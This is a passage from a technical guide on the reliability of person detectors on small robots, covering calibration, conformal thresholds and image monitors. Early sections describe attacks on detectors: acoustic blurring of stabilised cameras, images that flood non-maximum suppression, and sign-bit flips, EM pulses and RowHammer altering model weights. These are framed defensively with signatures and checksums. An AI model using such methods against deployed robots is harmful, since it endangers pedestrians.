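An attacker can use sound to blur the picture from a camera that moves its lens to compensate for shaking. The camera measures the shaking with a small motion sensor, and sound at the sensor's resonant frequency can produce false readings, which make the lens move when it should stay still. Developers of a slow robot can avoid this attack by choosing a simpler camera with a fixed lens and no stabilisation.

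Unlike a printed pattern, glare and heavy blur leave obvious traces in the image, and a robot can slow down or stop when it detects them. An attacker who uses glare or blur can then still halt the robot but is less likely to make it run into somebody.

### Overloading the box filter

Non-maximum suppression compares overlapping boxes with each other. With n boxes, it may need up to

n × (n − 1) / 2

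comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes but about 50 million for 10,000. An image designed to produce thousands of boxes can therefore delay the result, even if the boxes around real people are still correct. A bit flip can cause a milder version by accident. In the tests by Qutub and colleagues, flipped activations gave YOLOv3 an average of 333 additional false boxes in the affected COCO images.

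The usual defence is to limit the number of boxes that reach the filter. Qutub and colleagues' detectors allowed at most 1,000 detections, and a limit of 1,000 boxes before the filter would cap it at about 500,000 comparisons. But if the software keeps only the boxes with the highest scores, false boxes may displace the box around a real person. Detectors that produce one box per object without suppression avoid this delay, but many false objects can still slow the tracker and the planner. Checking the age of each result detects the delay wherever it arises.

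### Altered models

An attacker who can change a network's parameters can make it much less accurate by flipping only a few bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) selected individual parameters and flipped their sign bits. In YOLOv8-seg, a network that detects and outlines objects, one flip lowered average precision for boxes on COCO from 0.33 to 0.05. In one picture, the altered network no longer detected a dog and reported a bird on the dog's tail. In Mask R-CNN, one flip lowered the same score to about 0.01.

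Accidental sign-bit flips are almost harmless. Geissler and colleagues flipped random parameter bits, including sign bits, and found that almost all wrong answers came from flips in the top exponent bit. The attack works because it targets the few parameters on which the rest of the network depends. It may also evade activation limits, since changing a parameter from 0.5 to −0.5 leaves its magnitude the same and need not produce an unusually large activation.

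INT8 limits the damage from random bit errors, but it doesn't stop a deliberate attack. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that made an 8-bit image classifier malfunction by flipping 13 of its 93 million parameter bits. *The Weight of a Bit* studied electromagnetic pulses, which someone close to the chip can use to corrupt its memory, and found the first layers especially vulnerable. These layers have so few parameters that one pulse can affect them all, and every later layer depends on their output.

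A digital signature protects the model file while it is in storage or on its way to the robot. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and the robot does not load a file that doesn't match its signature. An attacker can still change the parameters after the robot loads the file. One technique, RowHammer, uses electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells to alter data without needing permission to access it.

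Runtime checksums can detect such changes. *The Weight of a Bit* describes RADAR, a method that stores a two-bit checksum for each group of parameters and checks it while the network runs. Two bits can take only four values, so some combinations of changes will leave the checksum the same. Longer checksums miss fewer changes but take more memory. An attacker who can also rewrite the stored checksums can defeat both short and long ones.

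### Why attacks have no failure rate

Neutrons strike at random, so engineers can calculate the expected number of missed detections by multiplying the bit-flip rate by the chance that a flip removes a bounding box and by the number of hours driven. This number grows in proportion to the number of robots, but neutron strikes are very unlikely to make two robots fail at the same moment.

None of this holds for attacks. If a printed pattern fools the detector in only 5 of 100 trials, the risk can still be higher than 5%, because an attacker can repeat the conditions of those five. A pattern or an altered file that works on one robot may also work on every robot with the same network. Running two copies of the network helps against a random bit flip in one of them, but a printed pattern that fools one copy also fools the other.

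Developers can state what they assume an attacker can reach. Anyone on the pavement can show a pattern to the camera or shine a lamp at it, so the robot should be able to stop without the detector's help. Changing the model file requires access to the robot or to the server that sends its updates, and an operator can restrict both. The server needs stronger protection than the individual robots because one altered update could reach the whole fleet.

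## What a detector's confidence scores can and cannot say

A detector also misses people without any attack or bit flip. The robot might be able to notice these misses from the detector's confidence scores. For example, it could slow down for a box with a score of 0.3 and stop for one with a score of 0.8, but only if the scores match how often the boxes are right.

A detector is calibrated if about 80% of its boxes with a score of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score. It is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, explains that the mismatch between score and accuracy can vary with the object's class, size and place in the image. A detector can therefore be calibrated on average but underconfident about small, distant people.

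With calibrated scores, developers can derive the confidence threshold from the harm each error does. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, let λ be the number of false alarms a developer would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs λp. Keeping it is the better choice when

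p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

A developer who accepts ten false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. Taylor and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a small model fitted to ordinary driving images. In fog, 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near 9.1% were real, so the rule would discard some boxes that it should keep.

### Measuring calibration

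The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a developer sorts the boxes into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its boxes that are right:

ECE = sum over bins of (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |average score − share right|

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes. Sixty have scores above 0.5, averaging 0.8, and 42 of them (70%) are right. The other forty average 0.3, and 16 of them (40%) are right. Then

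ECE = 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.3 − 0.4| = 0.1

Without bins, the detector would look almost perfectly calibrated, because the average score of all 100 boxes is 0.60 and 58% of them are correct. The overconfidence in one bin nearly cancels the underconfidence in the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) comes from image classification, where each image has one answer and the share of correct answers is the accuracy. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that ECE for detectors uses precision instead, which is the share of detections that are correct. Precision depends on how much overlap with the true box the developer requires. A location-aware version of ECE gives partial credit for a badly placed box. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues use this version in *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) for 3D detectors, which estimate positions and sizes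 in metres. A box whose centre is half a metre off counts as 0.75 of a correct detection, and one two metres off counts as zero.

Developers can also sort boxes by their position in the image. The review reports that calibration is generally worse at the edges than in the middle, which matters for a sidewalk robot because someone who steps in from the side first appears at the edge.

Calibration also varies with the network's design. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five 2D detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The YOLO models had the smallest calibration errors, but this doesn't mean they found most of the people. Across the detectors, mAP fell by up to 62.9% at night.

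### Noisy images and unfamiliar scenes

A score of 0.4 can have two causes. The image may be too noisy or blurred to show whether the shape is a person, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. A lamp helps with this. Or the image may be sharp, but the training data contained too few similar people, such as someone in a wheelchair under a rain cape. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training images help reduce it. A detector trained mostly on daytime images has both problems on a dark street.

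An ordinary confidence score is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes how networks often assign high scores to wrong answers when the images differ from the training data. Several methods are meant to correct the scores or add a separate measure of uncertainty.

### Rescaling the scores

The network first computes an unlimited number z for each box and then converts it into a score:

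score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Temperature scaling divides z by a fixed number T before this conversion. The developer runs the finished network on labelled images it was not trained on and chooses the T that makes the scores best fit the results. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.48 becomes 0.49.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this can't reduce accuracy, because it keeps the boxes in the same order. For the same reason, it finds no additional people. A score of exactly 0.5 doesn't change, so with a threshold of 0.5 the robot keeps the same boxes. The developer has to change the threshold for the robot to detect any of the people it missed.

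Platt scaling multiplies z by one number and adds another, so it can also correct scores that are all too low. Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase from old scores to new ones. It is more flexible, but according to *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026), its results vary more when there are few labelled images. All three methods take only a few operations per box, so even the smallest robot computer can run them.

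Quantization can change a detector's confidence scores, so developers should rescale them afterward. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) found that INT8 quantization lowered the accuracy of two image classifiers by about six points and of two others by one or two points, and suggests recalibrating some of them. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that quantization sometimes improved calibration in models that combine images and text, depending on the training data.

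The evidence is weaker for detectors of people. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained a small YOLOv8 detector to imitate a larger one and conclude that the small detector stays calibrated in INT8. Its precision in INT8 was 0.748, compared with 0.653 for the same network with ordinary training, and both had a recall of about 0.42. But they did not measure calibration error, and precision alone cannot show it. A detector whose boxes are right 75% of the time is overconfident if its average score is 0.95 and underconfident if it is 0.5. They also used a desktop graphics card and left tests on a Jetson to future work.

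Another approach prevents overconfidence during training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that image classifiers became much more overconfident late in training, while their accuracy barely improved. They use an earlier version of the network to restrain the later one. Rescaling is still the sensible first step for a detector. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of person detection in infrared images, cites a systematic comparison in which well-designed rescaling did better than calibration during training.

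### A variance for each edge

Scores don't show how accurately a box is placed. Developers can add four outputs to the network, one for each edge, that predict the standard deviation σ of that edge's position in pixels. During training, the network minimises

error² / (2σ²) + ln(σ)

for each edge. Suppose the left edge is 4 pixels off. With σ = 1, the result is 8. With σ = 4 it is 1.9, and with σ = 16 it is 2.8. Too small a σ makes the first term large, and too large a σ makes the second term large. The minimum is where σ equals the error. The network can't know the error in advance, so it learns the typical error for similar images.

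The bottom edge matters most to a robot that estimates distance from where a person's feet touch the ground. On level ground,

distance = focal length in pixels × camera height / pixels below the horizon

With a camera half a metre above the ground and a focal length of 554 pixels, the feet of someone 5 metres away appear 55 pixels below the horizon. If the standard deviation σ is 5 pixels, one standard deviation either way gives a distance between 4.6 and 5.5 metres, and the robot should plan for less than 5 metres.

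Predicting variances for a box takes little extra time, but the developer has to retrain the network. The variances mainly capture noise, and in an unfamiliar scene they can be as wrong as the box itself. Rahman and colleagues describe a lidar vehicle detector that combined predicted variances with random dropout for this reason.

### Repeated passes and ensembles

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this while the robot drives. The computer runs the same image through the network several times, with different units switched off each time, and groups the boxes that seem to belong to the same object. If the scores and positions within a group differ widely, the network is uncertain about that object.

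According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), developers can apply Monte Carlo dropout to an existing network by leaving dropout on during inference, but only if the network has dropout layers. The method often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and its results depend on the share of units it switches off.

The main obstacle for a robot is time, which grows in proportion to the number of passes, as *GroupEnsemble* (2026) explains. Ten passes at 50 milliseconds each take half a second, 0.45 seconds longer than one pass. The sidewalk robot in the earlier example would face that delay four times before braking and would travel another 4 metres. The repaired cucumber detector that Kaur and colleagues ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 would need 14 seconds for ten passes.

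*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 study in which Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes through a network that steers a car to estimate its uncertainty. In a driving simulator, they found that the uncertainty was a promising sign of an approaching crash. At 50 milliseconds per pass, however, the estimate would take 6.4 seconds, too long for a small robot to react in time. Developers can still use repeated passes on recorded images, where time doesn't matter, to choose which ones to label and add to the training data.

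An ensemble replaces the random passes with several separately trained networks. Rahman and colleagues cite a comparison in which ensembles performed strongly in image classification. An ensemble takes as long as the same number of dropout passes unless its networks run in parallel. It also needs memory for every network, and memory is scarce on a board like the warehouse rover's.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tried both methods on a 3D detector that uses six cameras around a car. Calibration error rose from 8.6% to 9.5% with six dropout passes and to 9.1% with six networks. Mean average precision fell from 38.3 to 36.9 and 33.2 respectively. They attribute this to the step that groups the boxes, which often merged neighbouring objects. It could also merge people walking side by side on a pavement. The same step removed any box that appeared in only one pass, so it would have discarded a person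 whom only one of the six networks found.

*GroupEnsemble* proposes a cheaper ensemble, but it depends on the design of DETR, a transformer-based detector, and small robots mostly run YOLO.

### Comparing objects with the training data

Density methods look for unfamiliar objects in a single pass through the network. The network represents each object as a list of numbers, called features, that later layers use to calculate its class and box. If a new object's features are unlike those of the training objects, its confidence score is less reliable.

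*Query2Uncertainty* does this in three steps. First, Beemelmanns and colleagues ran their detector on the training images and saved the 256 features of every correctly detected object. They then fitted a statistical model that gives a high density where many of these objects lie and a low density where there are few. When the detector finds a new object, the method looks up its density and adjusts the rescaling accordingly. With temperature scaling, for example,

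T for this object = T × (1 + γ × tanh(s × density deviation))

The density deviation measures how far the object's density is from the average, s sets how strongly T responds, and γ limits the change.

They tested it on normal images from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, and on versions of those images corrupted in ten ways, each at three strengths. The table gives the camera detector's calibration error in percent, with a separate correction for each class of object.

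| Correction | Normal | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Temperature scaling with density | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Using density lowered the error on corrupted images slightly, from 12.0% to 10.8% with one staircase for all classes. Treating each class separately helped more. Density brought a larger gain when the detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where it lowered the error of isotonic regression from 5.1% to 3.6%. Even the best method's error was more than twice as high on corrupted images as on normal ones.

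These are 3D detectors for cars, and a box can count as correct even if its centre is up to two metres from the true centre. For a sidewalk robot, two metres can be the whole stopping distance. Unlike them, a YOLO detector has no ready-made list of features for each object, so developers would have to choose which layer to take the features from.

The density calculation took 9 milliseconds for 300 objects on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and would take longer on a Jetson. A simpler density model is the better choice for a small robot, because it took only 0.6 milliseconds and raised the error from 7.2% to 7.4%.

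### Setting a margin with conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees an error rate, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes for ensembles and dropout. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by measuring the detector's errors on images that were not used to train it.

Suppose a developer has 99 people with boxes in held-out images. For each person, the developer measures how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box, and sorts these 99 numbers. For a coverage of 90%, the margin is the k-th smallest, where

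k = (n + 1) × coverage = 100 × 0.9 = 90

rounded up if necessary. If the 90th smallest number is 7, the robot widens every box by 7 pixels on each side.

If the next person comes from the same conditions as the other 99, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th-smallest held-out error, so the widened box contains the person at least 90% of the time. This holds for any detector, but a bad one needs a wide margin. The robot just moves each edge of the box outward by a fixed amount, which takes practically no time. For 99.9% coverage, the developer needs at least 999 people, because with fewer the required rank is beyond the end of the list of errors.

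The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the held-out images were taken by day and every error doubles at night. The 7-pixel margin then covers only people whose daytime error would have been 3.5 pixels or less. If 60 of the 99 errors were that small, coverage drops from 90% to about 60%. The new person's error is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, because night errors tend to rank among the largest. The drop in coverage has a limit, but that limit depends on how much the new images differ from the held-out ones, which Taylor and colleagues point out is unknown in practice.

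The held-out people also have to be separate examples. Ninety-nine frames of the same pedestrian provide little more information than one.

### Controlling the share of people missed

A margin covers only people the detector finds. If the detector finds one person out of ten and the widened box contains that person, coverage is 100%. To limit misses, developers have to use held-out images to set the confidence threshold itself. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold first, then the margin and the list of possible classes.

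For each held-out image, the developer calculates the share of people missed at a given threshold. The rule selects the highest threshold for which

(sum of the shares missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

The added 1 allows for the worst case, a new image in which the detector misses everyone. With 199 images and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the shares can total at most 39, an average of 19.6% per image.

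The right threshold differs between detectors. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two small YOLO detectors with nearly the same mAP. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the second missed 8.4%. A conformal rule designed to keep misses below 5% set typical thresholds of 0.277 for the first and 0.420 for the second, and both met the target on average. At these thresholds, the detectors gave false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of the harmless images, respectively. At the higher rate, a robot that processes 12.5 images per second would have a false alarm about every 3.5 seconds.

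Both detectors met the target only when all images were counted together. Each missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without fire, but lower miss rates on easier images brought the overall rate down. A robot could likewise meet a 5% target for all pedestrians while missing far more than 5% of the children.

Lowering the confidence threshold in poor conditions can keep the guarantee on missed objects, but it produces many more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x, a large detector, with a permitted miss rate of 20%. A threshold set on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night brought misses back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, enough to stop a robot that brakes for them from moving at all. In daytime fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image,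 but the robot would have to recognise the weather to choose between them.

### People without a box

Lowering the confidence threshold cannot recover a person for whom the network produces no box. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001, so no rule for choosing thresholds could have guaranteed a lower miss rate. The fire detectors had the same problem, and all the missed images that Sandireddy shows had a score of zero.

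People the detector misses don't affect its calibration either. Suppose 100 pedestrians pass a robot and its detector returns 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.9, of which 45 are right. Its calibration error is zero, although it has missed 55 people. Taylor and colleagues cite a real detector that was designed to estimate its own reliability. When its developers tested it on unfamiliar driving images, only 13% of its boxes were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects.

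Rescaling, predicted variances, density methods and conformal margins all need a box from the detector, so they can't flag a person it missed entirely. Repeated passes and ensembles can help if at least one pass finds the person, but they are too slow for most small robots. To warn of the remaining misses, a robot needs a check that doesn't depend on a box, such as a measure of image quality or a separate network that predicts where the detector is likely to miss someone.

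## Checking whether the image is fit to use

A runtime monitor checks a system during operation and warns of likely failure. An input monitor checks only the camera image, so it can warn the robot even when the detector returns no box. Some input monitors need only a few lines of arithmetic, while others are neural networks that measure how much an image differs from the training images.

### Simple checks

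Even when a camera views a still scene, noise changes some pixel values from one frame to the next. Two identical frames in a row therefore suggest that the camera has frozen. A new timestamp doesn't rule this out, because faulty software can put one on an old image. Completely black or white frames can be identical without a freeze, but a brightness check will detect them.

A brightness check counts the pixels at each brightness level and compares the counts with the normal range. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) reports that such rules, tested on a stereo camera for field robots, caught some deliberately introduced faults but missed at least one. The same test placed a white square with a black cross in the lower part of the camera's view and checked that the 3D output showed something there. A small robot could carry a similar mark on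 its bumper, which would test the lens, camera and software together, but only in one part of the image.

An average over the whole frame can hide a local fault. If the lower half of a frame is lost and the software fills it with black, an average brightness of 120 falls to 60, which may be normal at dusk. Checking each block of a grid separately reveals the missing half. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a toolkit that adds this fault and others, such as deposits on the camera's window, to recorded images. The toolkit saves its random settings so developers can test two versions of a check on the same faulty frames.

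Sharpness checks usually measure how abruptly brightness changes. Along a row of pixels, a common measure is

response = left neighbour − 2 × pixel + right neighbour

At a sharp edge between brightness levels of 50 and 200, the response reaches 150, but it reaches only 30 if blur spreads the edge over five equal steps. However, a plain wall gives a weak response even in perfect focus. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 produces typical responses of about 49, so a dark, noisy image can pass as sharp even when it is blurred.

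*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) detects a covered lens by comparing a surveillance camera's images with a clean reference. The reference stays fixed during an alarm because updating it would eventually make the method treat the covered view as normal. Room lights and large objects close to the camera cause similar changes, so the method has extra rules to exclude them. A moving robot's view changes too much for a single reference image. The robot can instead look for image blocks that stay the same while it drives, although a plain floor also produces such blocks.

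A neural network can locate dirt more precisely. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that networks that label individual pixels as dirty did better than networks that label whole tiles of the image. They also found that WoodScape, a collection of images from car cameras, had imprecise labels and an overlap between its training and test data. Scores on the original collection may therefore be too high.

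### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Simple checks catch only the faults that developers thought of. A learned monitor compares each image with the training images and warns if the image is too different from them (out-of-distribution). Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested such a monitor on Duckietown's toy-sized robot cars.

Their monitor is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of variables, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. For each variable, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when a variable strays from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty for each variable is

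½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This penalty is 0 for μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 for μ = 3 and σ = 1. After training, the robot needs only the encoder. The anomaly score is the sum of the penalties for the variables that respond most to the changes the monitor should detect. Unfamiliar images tend to have higher scores, but training doesn't guarantee this because it includes no unfamiliar images.

### The braking test

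In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran this monitor on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. They trained it on 2,350 street images and then on about 620 images of a clear Duckietown lane. The robot drove towards an obstacle 70 cm away and braked when the anomaly score exceeded a threshold.

The robot hit the obstacle in five of 40 runs, ten with each of four obstacles, giving a reported success rate of 87.5%. Duckietown repeats this rate in a project summary without the number of runs. With only 40 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

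The experiment tested obstacle detection more than protection against bad images. An image counted as unfamiliar if an obstacle stood in the lane, and the steering software used no neural network that could have failed on such an image.

Every run also had an obstacle, so the success rate doesn't show how often the robot would stop with no obstacle present. The threshold was the 80th percentile of the scores for familiar images, so about one clear-lane image in five would trigger the brakes. The monitor processed about seven images per run, so false alarms alone would stop the robot in about 79% of runs if they were independent. The stopping positions are better evidence that the monitor responded to the obstacle, because the robot stopped within 20 cm of it in 20 runs and more than 60 cm away in only two.

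The five collisions happened because the result came too late. In each case, an image taken before the impact scored above the threshold. The monitor's median running time was 0.54 seconds (the paper prints "542sec", evidently meaning milliseconds). The camera delivered about 16 frames in that time, and the monitor skipped nearly all of them. The last two calculations before each collision took longer, between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds.

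If an obstacle comes into range just after the monitor has taken a frame, the robot can't respond until the monitor has processed that frame and the next one. In the slowest case, this took 2.5 seconds. A robot moving at only 0.24 m/s covers 60 cm in that time, the full length of the zone in which it was supposed to stop. Yuhas and colleagues calculated from the recorded scores that a lower threshold would have reduced collisions, but would also have made the robot stop more often for obstacles still too far away to matter.

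### Making the monitor fit

Smaller images make the monitor faster. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a search program to find suitable image sizes and formats. They measured accuracy as the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. Changing from 224 × 224-pixel colour images to 29 × 29 grey ones, and from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, lowered the combined accuracy for brightness and rain only slightly, from 0.831 to 0.817.

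A combined score like this can hide a complete failure on one kind of fault. With colour images of 26 × 26 pixels, the monitor's accuracy was 0.823 for changes in brightness but 0.5 for rain, which is no better than chance. Software generated the rain, and real rain may look different in the images.

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, compressed a VAE-based monitor to run on the Jetson Nano. INT8 quantisation reduced it from 67 to 18 MB. The compressed monitor took 56 milliseconds per image with static ranges and 90 with dynamic ranges. Before compression, the monitor recognised 95.5% of the overly bright images but also gave false alarms on 25% of the normal ones. A robot that braked for every alarm would therefore stop too often to make much progress, even if the monitor ran quickly.

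These running times also get much longer when the monitor shares the computer with other software. In *Demo Abstract* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022), a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory ran a monitor, a YOLOv7-tiny detector and lane-following software together. When the researchers dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, the detector stopped finding the rubber ducks that stood in for pedestrians. The monitor analysed movement between frames, because falling confetti moves differently from the road.

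The monitor took about 53 milliseconds when it ran alone but up to 800 when all three programs ran together. At 2.2 m/s, the sidewalk robot in the earlier examples would travel almost 1.8 metres in 800 milliseconds. The object detector slowed down even more, probably because the memory was full. Yuhas and Easwaran report that the robot stopped for the confetti and completed a clear track without a false alarm, but they don't say how many runs they made.

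A monitor can therefore make a robot less safe if it delays the detector. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) chose the settings of the monitor and the braking network together. This lowered the risk in their model by 42.3% without using more computing resources.

### Lowering the confidence threshold for poor images

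A robot doesn't have to stop whenever an image is poor. It can also keep boxes with lower confidence scores, as Kees and colleagues propose. Their monitor calculates twelve statistics for each image:

- brightness, contrast, colourfulness, saturation, sharpness and skewness (how lopsided the spread of brightness is)
- the shares of overexposed and underexposed pixels
- two measures related to signal and noise
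- two measures of how much fine and coarse detail the image contains

A small neural network called a normalizing flow learns which combinations of these statistics are common in the training images, which come from BDD100k, a collection of street scenes from the United States. It converts the twelve statistics into twelve new numbers z that follow a standard normal distribution for the training images. The log-likelihood of an image is then

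L = ln(stretch) − ½ × (sum of the squares of z) − 6 ln(2π)

The stretch is the factor by which the network expands the space around the image's statistics. L is high when many training images have similar statistics and low when few do. L can be greater than zero because it is the logarithm of a density, not a probability.

Kees and colleagues tested the monitor on five images with increasing darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and shifted pixel rows. L fell as each of the six faults worsened, though at different rates. When they replaced the twelve statistics with features from ResNet-18, an image classifier, the monitor could not reliably detect any of the faults. They explain that such features describe what is in the image and largely ignore its quality.

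The monitor then sets the detector's confidence threshold:

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 × (L − 33)) + ½, but at most 0.7

For three values of L, this gives

L = 23: ½ tanh(−1.5) + ½ ≈ 0.05

L = 33: ½ tanh(0) + ½ = 0.5

L = 43: ½ tanh(1.5) + ½ ≈ 0.95, which the cap reduces to 0.7

With L = 23, the robot keeps a box with a score of 0.1, which it would discard in a better image. Kees and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.7 on two detectors. The table gives averages per frame.

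| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, variable | Precision, fixed | Precision, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

YOLO's recall improved on 377 images, while its precision fell on 25 and rose on two. It found more people with little increase in false alarms, but it still missed more than half of the people in an average frame.

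The comparison doesn't show that the monitor is useful. The variable threshold is never above 0.7, so it keeps every box that the fixed threshold keeps, and recall could not have fallen. Because 33 is also roughly the median L of the training images, about half of ordinary images get a threshold of 0.5 or lower, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 might have worked just as well. A fairer test would compare the variable threshold's recall with that of a fixed threshold that also gives a precision of 0.984.

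L may contain useful information, since YOLO tended to miss more people in images with a low L when the threshold was fixed at 0.7. Lowering the threshold for these images makes sense, but the results don't show how much this improves on lowering it for all images.

The twelve statistics describe the whole image, so they can barely change when dirt hides one person. A 40 × 100 pixel box around a pedestrian covers 0.4% of a 1280 × 720 image. If mud turned the whole box from white to black, the image's average brightness would change by only about one level out of 255. Kees and colleagues recognise this problem and plan to measure quality within individual boxes. That would not help if the detector drew no box around the pedestrian, but measuring quality in each block of a grid would cover the whole image.

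They warn that a completely spoiled image would keep the vehicle from setting off, but this would happen only if the network still returned boxes. A black image may produce none, even at a threshold close to zero, and the robot would then keep driving without a usable image. It is safer to have a separate rule that stops the robot when L is extremely low.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

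A detector can work well on an image unlike those it was trained on and fail on one that resembles them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both problems with a small YOLO detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. Their monitor calculates each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of the four is outside the usual range for the training images.

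The detector counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or gave a false alarm, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all images in each test.

| Images | Detector wrong | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
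| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |

In strong fog, the monitor caught almost all the errors, but it also rejected 94% of the images the detector handled correctly. A robot with this monitor would stop in fog even where its detector still worked. With strong noise, the monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable because the detector was wrong on most of them.

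Frosted-glass blur caused the opposite problem. It almost doubled the detector's errors, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same as for ordinary images (19.1%). The blur hardly moved the four statistics outside their usual ranges. Even on ordinary images, the monitor caught only about a fifth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

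Even a monitor that recognised every unfamiliar image would miss some errors, because classifiers also make errors on familiar images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers with a simulated monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, the monitor missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

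It is also unclear how much an image must change before it counts as unfamiliar. In one of their examples, a classifier was right on 94% of the original images, 80% at twice the brightness, 55% at three times and 38% at four times. A monitor that treats all the brightened images as unfamiliar will reject many correct answers at twice the brightness.

A new mural behind a pedestrian may make the image unfamiliar without affecting detection. A child in a dark coat, half hidden by a parked car, may be hard to detect even in an image with normal brightness and sharpness. If the training data includes many night images, the monitor can also rate a dark street as familiar even when the detector finds few of the people there.

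Monitors that use a trained network's features or uncertainty have a related weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that an image can produce unusual features or high uncertainty without being unfamiliar. They found that larger models and more data did not fix this, and that methods that estimate the density of images also have limitations.

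Developers should therefore set a monitor's limits by checking when the detector misses people. They can also leave out the training images on which the detector fails, so that the monitor doesn't learn to accept similar ones. Guérin and colleagues tried this with a monitor that uses a classifier's internal features. The share of errors it caught rose only from 75% to 77%, but the change adds no computation while the robot is driving.

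## Predicting that the detector has missed someone

A monitor that checks only the image rejects many frames that the detector handles well and accepts many in which it misses someone. Developers can instead train a second model to recognise the frames in which their detector fails. This failure predictor usually takes the detector's activations as input. The computer has already calculated these, so the predictor can add little computation.

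### Learning from the detector's own misses

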